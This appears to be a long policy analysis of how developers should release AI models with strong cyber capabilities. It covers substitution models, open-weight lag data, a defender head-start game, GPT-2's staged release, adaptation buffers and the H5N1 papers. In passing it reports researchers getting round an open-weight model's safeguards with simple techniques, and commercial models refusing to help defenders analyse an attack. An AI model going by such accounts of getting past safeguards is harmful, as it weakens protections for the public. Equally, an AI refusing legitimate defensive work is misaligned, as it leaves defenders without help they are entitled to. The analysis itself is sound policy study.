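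Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to the principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this concession central to its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when one party can spoil a joint project. If a shared defence needed findings from every developer, a single overcautious developer could block it by withholding its own.

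### Who finds a substitute first

Withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. Commey's paper contains a mathematical model of this problem, with three groups of people. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are a large, scattered population of maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money. A developer that already has a dangerous model chooses one of four policies:

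- **Controlled access:** people use the model only through a service that the developer hosts or restricts.
- **A defender-first window:** chosen defenders get the model early, and the developer later publishes the weights with safeguards.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

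Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one stays constant from day to day, so its average wait in years is 1 divided by its yearly rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so a new foreign release shortens the wait even for attackers who were already trying to steal the original.

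Commey's main result is that restricting a model gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders, on average, exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey discounts the future, so that access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. Under restriction, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years of access, where ρ is the discount rate of 0.35. This expression always rises with λ. Immediate release would give everyone 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. At the baseline rates, restriction gives attackers 2.09 and defenders 1.90, so withholding the model reduces attackers' access by 0.77 and defenders' by 0.95. Defenders still find a substitute first 42% of the time at these rates.

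Developers can also consider whom a release would help most by a given date. After one year of restriction, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute, and defenders have a 50% chance. Release would raise both chances to 100%, which is a larger increase for defenders. The increase would be largest for opportunistic attackers, who might otherwise have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

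Commey argues against any simple conclusion in favour of release, giving two examples in which it adds more to attackers' capability than to defenders'. In the first, defenders find substitutes for the model quickly (λ = 1.5) and attackers slowly (λ = 0.2), and release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'. In the second, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders (λ = 2 and 0.5), but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. Release then adds 0.68 units of capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders.

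A defender-first window is meant to escape this dilemma by giving the model to defenders alone for a while. It works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability that a representative defender succeeds is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

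The fraction is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. At Commey's baseline, defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 per year, or in about five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. Extending it indefinitely would raise that to only 72%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds just 11% of the time, and no window could succeed more than one time in nine. We therefore can't tell much from the length of a head start unless we also know how fast defenders can act.

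### How far open-weight models trail

Commey chose these rates as illustrations. The closest thing to a measurement of them is the lag between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs as well. AISI's first public analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

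The lower figure comes from 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws and analysing compiled programs. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI also found the two models comparable in its own tests. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than exercises. It also suspects that it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

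The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts.

The gap has stayed roughly the same size with later releases. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. AISI reported on 8 December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that a newer Moonshot model had matched Mythos 5 on three new network simulations.

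| Open-weight model | Measured by | Comparable closed models | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short exercises | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, network simulations | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, combined index | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | AISI, new network simulations | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

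Individual tests can give a very different impression. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, within about ten weeks of Fable's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on general ability.

Anthropic's researchers think the delay was useful. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with a similar ability to build complete exploits. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its programme worked, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Still, if the two models are as similar as the paper claims, Anthropic had about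 five months before GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits.

The lag between releases can overstate or understate the delay to attackers. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who can download it cannot use it. Well-funded attackers may not have to wait for a download. Reports in April 2026 of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview suggested that a restricted model could reach people Anthropic had not approved. Attackers might also build better software around weaker models. Aisle, a security firm, claimed in June that its AI agents were already outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A firm's claim about its own product is weak evidence, but the same article noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models.

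If attackers needed five months on average, Commey's formula would give a one-year defender-first window a 51% chance of success, compared with 70% at the baseline. Withholding appears to delay many attackers by months rather than years.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Commey combines each policy's gains and losses into one measure of welfare. It includes the benefits of wide access, the harm that grows as attackers pull ahead of defenders, misuse by opportunistic attackers, and a one-time loss from releases that can't be recalled. The table shows each policy's baseline score, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better, and the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which that policy came out best.

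| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of cases won |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the range of values that Commey allowed for each of thirteen inputs, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The best window at the baseline lasted 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed no window longer than two years.

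Controlled access won 2.5% of cases in the quartile with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quartile with the most. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers had a smaller, opposite effect, reducing controlled access's share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Anyone deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore consider unskilled attackers at least as carefully as foreign intelligence services.

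In a simplified version of the model, harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability, and release becomes better than controlled access once sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate above ρθ/(1 − θ). Here θ is the advantage controlled access would have if they never found one, as a fraction of the harm they would do with permanent access. Release is therefore better if they take less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute when θ is one half, or less than about 11 months when θ is three quarters. There may be no such threshold, because opportunistic misuse can be bad enough to justify control however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute, or the benefits of access can be large enough to justify release however slowly they do.

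If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not affect that state's capability. The only reasons to withhold it are then to stop other misuse and avoid permanent losses. Under Commey's inequality for this case, safeguarded release is better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the added misuse, exceed the discount rate multiplied by the one-off loss.

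In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the cybersecurity researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the benefits of wide access are much larger than supporters of restriction think. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, he says, and the professional testers his employers hired to try it succeeded alarmingly often. More zero-days would therefore do little for skilled attackers, whereas AI agents could help defenders clear a vast backlog of flaws and mistakes. He thinks the tools to do this will come from letting students, open-source volunteers and security staff of every level experiment with the best models.

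In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before they release it. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models whose developers watch for abuse. He concludes that developers should offer their strongest closed models widely, monitor their use, and respond quickly to misuse. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai had made a related case for GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams.

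An attack in July 2026 gave some support to the worry about defenders being excluded. An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, commercial models refused to process the real attack commands, so the staff used a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Safeguards plainly obstructed defenders in this case, but nobody ran a controlled comparison, and one incident cannot show how often this happens.

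Saxe's argument about skilled attackers does not cover unskilled ones. Mythos may add little for a team that can already break into any company, but it may greatly help a teenager or minor fraudster who could not. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several kinds of attacker who have historically had limited technical ability, including terrorists, political activists and thrill seekers who use ready-made tools. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried it would make hacking easier for people with little skill.

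This reply is stronger against open weights than against the monitored services Saxe mainly recommends, because unskilled attackers are probably the least able to get past a classifier or hide from the developer's staff. Saxe needs a different argument for open weights. He argues that if American companies do not publish strong models, much of the democratic world will run software under China's indirect control. He considers that danger far greater than the added help to attackers, but he gives no estimate of either.

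Saxe also argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should already have caused a surge in successful break-ins, and by July it had not. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence changed, and it may have started to. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the run of critical flaws disclosed in October, which some people called "Black October", as the moment when the risks began to materialise. But a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been used in a break-in, and many of the disclosures may show defenders finding flaws first. Lambert himself took a report that security responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working.

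The wider literature does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, considered how AI would affect each, and concluded that the field was too varied for a single answer. The most important missing figures may be how many attackers could act only if a model were publicly released, and how much damage they would do. Commey lists both among the quantities nobody has measured.

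A developer's own interests can also distort its judgment about whether to withhold a model. Controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, and open release can win a company market share while other people are harmed by misuse.

### What a developer cannot take back

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to test its safeguards first. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing with vetted partners before publishing them under a permissive licence. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

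That result also matters for Commey's most successful policy, safeguarded open weights, which did well partly because the baseline assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. If simple techniques defeat the safeguards, the true figure could be much lower, which would strengthen the case for keeping the weights private.

A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it after release, as happened with Fable 5. Some consequences outlast the withdrawal, since stolen medical records can't be made private again and rivals can train their own models on the service's answers. But the developer can stop the service from doing more damage, so irreversibility is a strong reason to withhold weights and a much weaker reason to withhold a monitored service.

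Delay can also do permanent harm. If a hospital's records leak through a flaw that a withheld model would have found, the hospital can't make them private again. Waiting lets the developer decide again with better information, but this is worth less once attackers can download an equally capable model. Commey proposes that developers reconsider whenever comparable foreign weights are released, running costs fall sharply, people are found removing safeguards, or promised protections fail to arrive. By that standard, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November gave Anthropic a reason to reconsider whatever Mythos 5 abilities it still withholds.

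## Giving defenders a head start before wider release

The order in which defenders and attackers get a new model may matter more than whether the developer releases it. Suppose the model can find a serious flaw in the software that hospitals use for patient records. If the software's maker and a criminal gang get the model on the same day, both can start looking for the flaw at once. If neither gets it, the flaw stays in place until someone finds it another way. The maker gains time only if it gets the model before the gang does.

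### GPT-2 in 2019

AI developers released models in stages well before any model could find such flaws. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. Researchers usually published such models in full, but OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam or abusive posts in bulk. It released the other three over the next nine months.

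| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Before releasing the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI shared it with outside researchers and watched for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the results. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2 but had no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

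Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Journalists had learned about the model before the announcement and wrote alarming stories about a version most scientists could not test. Anima Anandkumar, then at NVIDIA, complained that OpenAI was spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. In August, two Brown University researchers published their own copy of the largest model, which they said had cost about $50,000 to train, so by then the delay was not stopping anyone with money and skill.

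The lack of misuse does not settle who was right. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were public for months without causing obvious harm, which suggests that the danger was small, but OpenAI could not have collected that evidence if it had released the full model in February. GPT-2 is a better precedent for releasing a model gradually than for giving defenders a head start. Outside researchers could study the model and build detectors, but they could not fix people's vulnerability to convincing fake news the way a software patch fixes a security flaw.

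### A race in which the defender has further to go

Software defenders do have something to repair, although they must complete more steps than an attacker. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by committing to a window of W weeks during which only the defender has the new AI model. A window of zero is a public release. The developer can also embargo the model, which leaves both sides with the previous one for all 48 weeks of the game. The defender and the attacker then make the best moves they can. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game because one player commits first and the others respond.

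Every week, the defender and the attacker can each attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to detect the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks, a figure the researchers took from an industry report that put the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once a patch is out, the attacker may also be able to find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one.

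A better AI model raises each side's chance of completing a step in a given week. For Mythos Preview, the researchers put these chances at 31% for detecting a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping a tested patch always takes one week. A step with a weekly chance p takes 1/p weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs

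1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

to build an exploit, and the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

to ship a patch. Doing the same sums with the estimates for the other models, for a single flaw and without the shortcut, gives these averages:

| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
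| Both have OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Estimates by Landolt and colleagues suggest that attackers only recently became faster than defenders, although the paper describes the attacker as faster in general. With GPT-4o or o4-mini, the defender would usually have shipped a patch before the attacker had built an exploit. The attacker became faster with Opus 4.5, and the lead grew much larger with Mythos Preview, which improved exploit-building more than patch-writing. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone puts the defender ahead again by about a week and a half, although users still have to install the patch.

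The full game has two flaws and includes the shortcut. When both sides always have the newest model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Welfare is negative because it counts losses from attacks, where one unit is a week's attack on an unpatched flaw, plus a small penalty for the defender's work. The researchers call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

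A longer window protects the defender for longer, but it also costs the developer sales and everyone else the use of the model. The researchers subtract 0.05 for each week of delay, so the developer's payoff is

U(W) = u(W) − 0.05W

where u(W) is the defender's welfare. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with public release, and the delay costs 1.2.

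To test how much their results depended on their estimates, the researchers varied the weekly chances at random and solved the game 150 times for each of four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. A head start beat both public release and an embargo in 80% to 95% of runs, with the highest share for Mythos Preview.

### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The researchers estimated the weekly chances, which nobody has measured, by having a panel of five "experts" convert the results of hacking and programming tests. All five were the language model GPT-5.1 playing different roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, so they could easily share the same mistakes. The random draws varied the estimates only about as much as the panel disagreed. The 80% to 95% figure is therefore good evidence that the result holds despite modest errors, but a mistake common to the whole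 panel could still overturn it.

The length of the window is even less certain. The researchers had no public data on the losses from delay, so they tried a range of values and chose one from the middle, where the decision was not obvious. Larger losses would shorten the window. Fewer flaws would too, and with one flaw to fix instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The random draws used the one-flaw version, so they do not directly support the 24-week figure. Anthropic's partners had thousands of flaws to fix and many teams working at once.

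The game also assumes that the attacker gets the new model on the day the window closes, not earlier through theft or from a rival developer. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months, so many attackers could have a substitute before or soon after a 24-week window ended. Commey's formula for a defender-first window allows for this.

The game has a single defender, who always has the new model and can see exactly how far the attacker has got. In practice there are thousands of defenders, and a developer has to decide how many to include. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. More participants can fix more software, but they also create more chances for someone to misuse their access or lose control of it. Because the game has only one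 defender, it cannot be used to work out how many a developer should include.

Some of the game's lessons do not depend on exact numbers. The outcome was most sensitive to how quickly the defender could test and write patches, so a developer may do more good by helping maintainers with this work than by sending them longer lists of flaws. Quick installation matters too. With two flaws and slow installation, the attacker used the shortcut up to 54% of the time, but the shortcut became useless once users could finish installing a patch in just over two weeks. A head start that ends as soon as the patches ship may therefore leave attackers with both a better model and patches that reveal the flaws.

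### How long real head starts have lasted

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days (nine weeks) later. A 24-week window would have run until 22 September. Even the one-flaw version of the game usually produces a longer wait than Anthropic's, with a median of 12 weeks and most results between 9 and 15. Landolt and colleagues also allow 63 days for users to install a patch. On that assumption, a patch shipped on the first day of Glasswing would have reached the last users just as Fable 5 came out.

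Public release in the game gives attackers full access, but Fable 5 came with safeguards. An attacker who could not get past them gained little in June and may have had to wait for GLM-5.3 in August. An attacker who could get past them waited nine weeks, and anyone with unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April did not wait at all. The length of a head start therefore depends on the attacker.

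Google's first attempt was much shorter. On 30 September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, with early access for the US government. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust, starting with subscribers to its most expensive tier, but gave no date beyond "soon" (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

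Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers around the world. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Google also invited hundreds more organisations into its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders a version of Argon without the safeguards that block cyber work. Some of Google's partners had been getting the model since September, so their head start may have been as long as six weeks.

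A few weeks with friendly testers can reveal a good deal about a model's safeguards, but most defenders need much longer to find flaws, write patches and get people to install them. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises trusted partners "a critical head start against cyber threats", but Google's stated condition for wider access to Argon concerned the model's robustness. A developer can restrict a model either to give defenders time to repair the world's software or to improve its own safeguards, and the safeguards may be ready long before the software is repaired. The vetted defenders kept a less restricted version after 13 October, so they still had some advantage over ordinary customers.

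Google did much the same with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reported that selected cyber defenders would get it first and that Google had set no date for releasing it to anyone else. Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026) reported that in early November Google was still testing Carbon with those defenders and the US government while refining its safeguards. If Google repeats this with every model, its chosen defenders will almost always be one model ahead of the public. Landolt and colleagues left the study of repeated releases for future work.

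### What a developer owes while the window is open

A head start needs a justification that lasts as long as the restriction does. The argument runs:

1. A head start keeps a useful model from people who could use it, including other defenders.
2. It is justified only while the delay gives others enough protection to outweigh that loss.
3. Outsiders cannot judge this for themselves, because the developer and its partners have most of the evidence.
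4. The developer therefore owes outsiders a way to tell when the head start should end, and evidence of progress towards that point.

An end date is the simplest way to meet this obligation. Security researchers who report a flaw to a software maker commonly allow 90 days before they publish it, sometimes with 30 more. Landolt and colleagues cite an economic model in which a deadline makes the software maker patch sooner. Their own game leaves this effect out because its defender works equally hard throughout. Real companies have competing priorities, and a partner that expects to keep its advantage indefinitely may postpone testing patches.

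A fixed date could also force a developer to release a model before anyone is ready. An exit test avoids this by ending the restriction when a set result is reached. A developer could promise to widen access once 80% of the machines running the affected programs had installed fixes for the most serious flaws, or once an open-weight model matched the withheld one. If neither happened within six months, the developer might have to publish a new decision and its reasons, but would not have to release the model. The 80% figure is only an example, but outsiders could check the developer's conduct against it.

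A head start has to be judged by how much it protects users. Suppose a programme finds 100 serious flaws in equally popular software products. Maintainers write patches for 60, and half of the affected users install each patch. The developer could truthfully announce 100 discoveries, even though the programme had removed only 30% of the exposure. Publishing details of the unpatched flaws would help attackers, but the developer can report totals across many products without naming any of them. It can also report the age of the oldest unpatched flaws, which would show whether the programme had stalled.

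Anthropic and Google both stated conditions of a sort, but these concerned the safety of their own models, so the companies could meet them even if no hospital had patched its computers. The developers would also judge for themselves whether they had met the conditions.

Extensions need particular care because a developer's interests can favor a head start that is too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer weighing its own losses from delay may choose a shorter window than would be best for society. A developer that earns high fees from restricted access, or has close ties to the governments and large companies it admits, may prefer a longer one. Saying only that the model remains dangerous does not help outsiders tell caution from self-interest, since that may be just as true in a year. The developer should say what defenders will do with the extra time, how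 much protection this should add, and why the original period was too short.

In the Landolt game, extending the head start by a week is worthwhile only if it improves the defender's welfare by more than the 0.05 penalty for that week. Nobody can calculate this precisely for a real programme, but the comparison is still useful. If partners fixed most of the important flaws in the first three months and hardly any in the fourth, the developer has little reason to ask for a fifth. If a well-organised group of hospitals needs three more weeks to install patches that already exist, the case for extending the head start is much stronger.

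A fixed release date helps defenders plan. Critics might object that attackers could also prepare for it, for example by listing unpatched systems and starting work on them that morning. But attackers may get a similar capability elsewhere, on a day that nobody announces.

### Adaptation buffers

Many of the measures that protect people from a dangerous capability do not require access to the model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when people can see a capability coming and when it becomes widely available. She wants governments and companies to use that time to make society less vulnerable.

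Toner is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into models. She accepts that terrorists or criminals might use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, but doubts that anyone could keep a given capability from them indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Governments can keep track of who is able to build the world's most advanced model, because that will always take enormous computing power. But a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, takes fewer chips to reach each year.

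Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

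Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, as they do when they keep their best models private. They can also forecast it earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Forecasting starts the buffer sooner without restricting access, but it helps only if people believe the forecast and act on it. In cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used defensive tools, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

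A head start for selected defenders is only one part of an adaptation buffer. A power company outside Project Glasswing could still have used the spring of 2026 to replace old equipment, separate its control systems from its office network and practise restoring service. But it would have needed to know roughly what was coming and when, so a developer that restricts access has more reason to share its forecasts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for more work of this kind to complement measures that change what AI systems can do.

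Some people believe that defenders can stay one model ahead, using each new model to protect against attackers who have the previous one. Google's successive models, Argon and Carbon, would fit this plan. Toner thinks it can work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one part of adaptation. A better model may find every flaw in a hospital's network within a day, but the hospital still needs money, staff and a quiet period to replace the machines.

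The main weakness of Toner's proposal is that the buffer may be too short, as she admits. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by only a few months, countries will have little time to overhaul their infrastructure. A short buffer increases the value of early forecasts and of protections that work against many kinds of attack, but it does not make permanent restriction any easier to achieve.

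### Biology, where nobody can ship a patch

A software company can correct a flaw once and send the correction to millions of computers, but biology has no equivalent. Companies developed the Covid-19 vaccines at record speed, yet Britain did not authorise one until December 2020, almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published in January. A 24-week head start that began when the genome was published would have ended in late June.

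The Landolt game was not built for biology, but changing one of its assumptions shows the problem with slow distribution. Suppose a new protection takes ten years to reach everyone, instead of nine weeks. Even if it became available on the first day of a 24-week head start, it would cover less than 5% of people by the end. The head start would delay attacks but do little to reduce the damage they caused.

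Scientists faced a related problem in 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made flu viruses with H5N1 genes that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Both teams wanted to publish their methods. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the general conclusions and omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

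The US government planned a form of restricted access, sharing those details only with scientists and health officials who needed them, but this proved hard to arrange. Someone would have had to choose recipients in many countries and stop them from passing the information on. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that this was not practical, given how urgently health officials needed the results, and favoured full publication after a delay. On 30 March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

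The disagreement was about how much defenders would gain from the details. Supporters of publication thought laboratories monitoring bird flu could watch for the changes the two teams had identified, and that nobody could know in advance which laboratory would need to. Opponents thought this benefit was uncertain, whereas publication was irreversible and a single misuse could cause a pandemic. A laboratory that recognises a dangerous virus can raise the alarm, but it cannot remove the danger as a programmer can by fixing a flaw in code.

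Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The extension may well have been justified, because governments needed the time to review their safety rules. Still, it shows that a short precaution can last longer than planned when it depends on other people's work.

Vetted access is easier to arrange for an AI model than it was for the flu papers. A scientist can forward a paper to anyone, but a biomedical research organisation with access to Mythos 5.2 cannot pass on the model, and Anthropic can end that access. But a model could be more dangerous than a paper, because it can answer follow-up questions and help a novice correct mistakes.

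This sort of access is more like a licence than a head start, because a vaccine laboratory can do valuable work with a restricted model for years without making the model safe for everyone else to use. Waiting for patches would make no sense here, but a developer can still name the protections that would justify wider access and review the restriction on a fixed schedule. Toner's suggestions include monitoring and screening access to key materials such as made-to-order DNA, better disease detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch because she is not an expert in biosecurity.

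Governments, laboratories and manufacturers would have to do most of the work on protections. The developer's part is to tell them early what its models can do for a novice and how soon others are likely to match them. Toner thinks the buffer before others catch up has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If the protections take ten years and open-weight models catch up in two, the developer's restrictions will cover only the first two years, and planners need to know that from the start.

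## Reporting the flaws a withheld model finds

A developer can withhold a model and still share what the model finds. To protect a hospital from a flaw that Mythos Preview discovered, the maker of the hospital's software needs to learn about the flaw and write a patch, but the hospital doesn't need access to the model. The usual reasons for withholding a model are weak reasons for withholding a private report to the software maker, because the report describes a single mistake and gives nobody the ability to find more. The duty to warn is also clearest here, because the software maker can act on the warning.

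### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers already have a routine for such reports. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the maker of the flawed software first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it.
2. The finder sends the report privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days.
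3. The maker checks the report, then writes and tests a patch.
4. The maker ships the patch, often with a CVE number, an identifier that lets security staff everywhere refer to the same flaw.
5. Users install the patch.
6. The finder publishes the technical details. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

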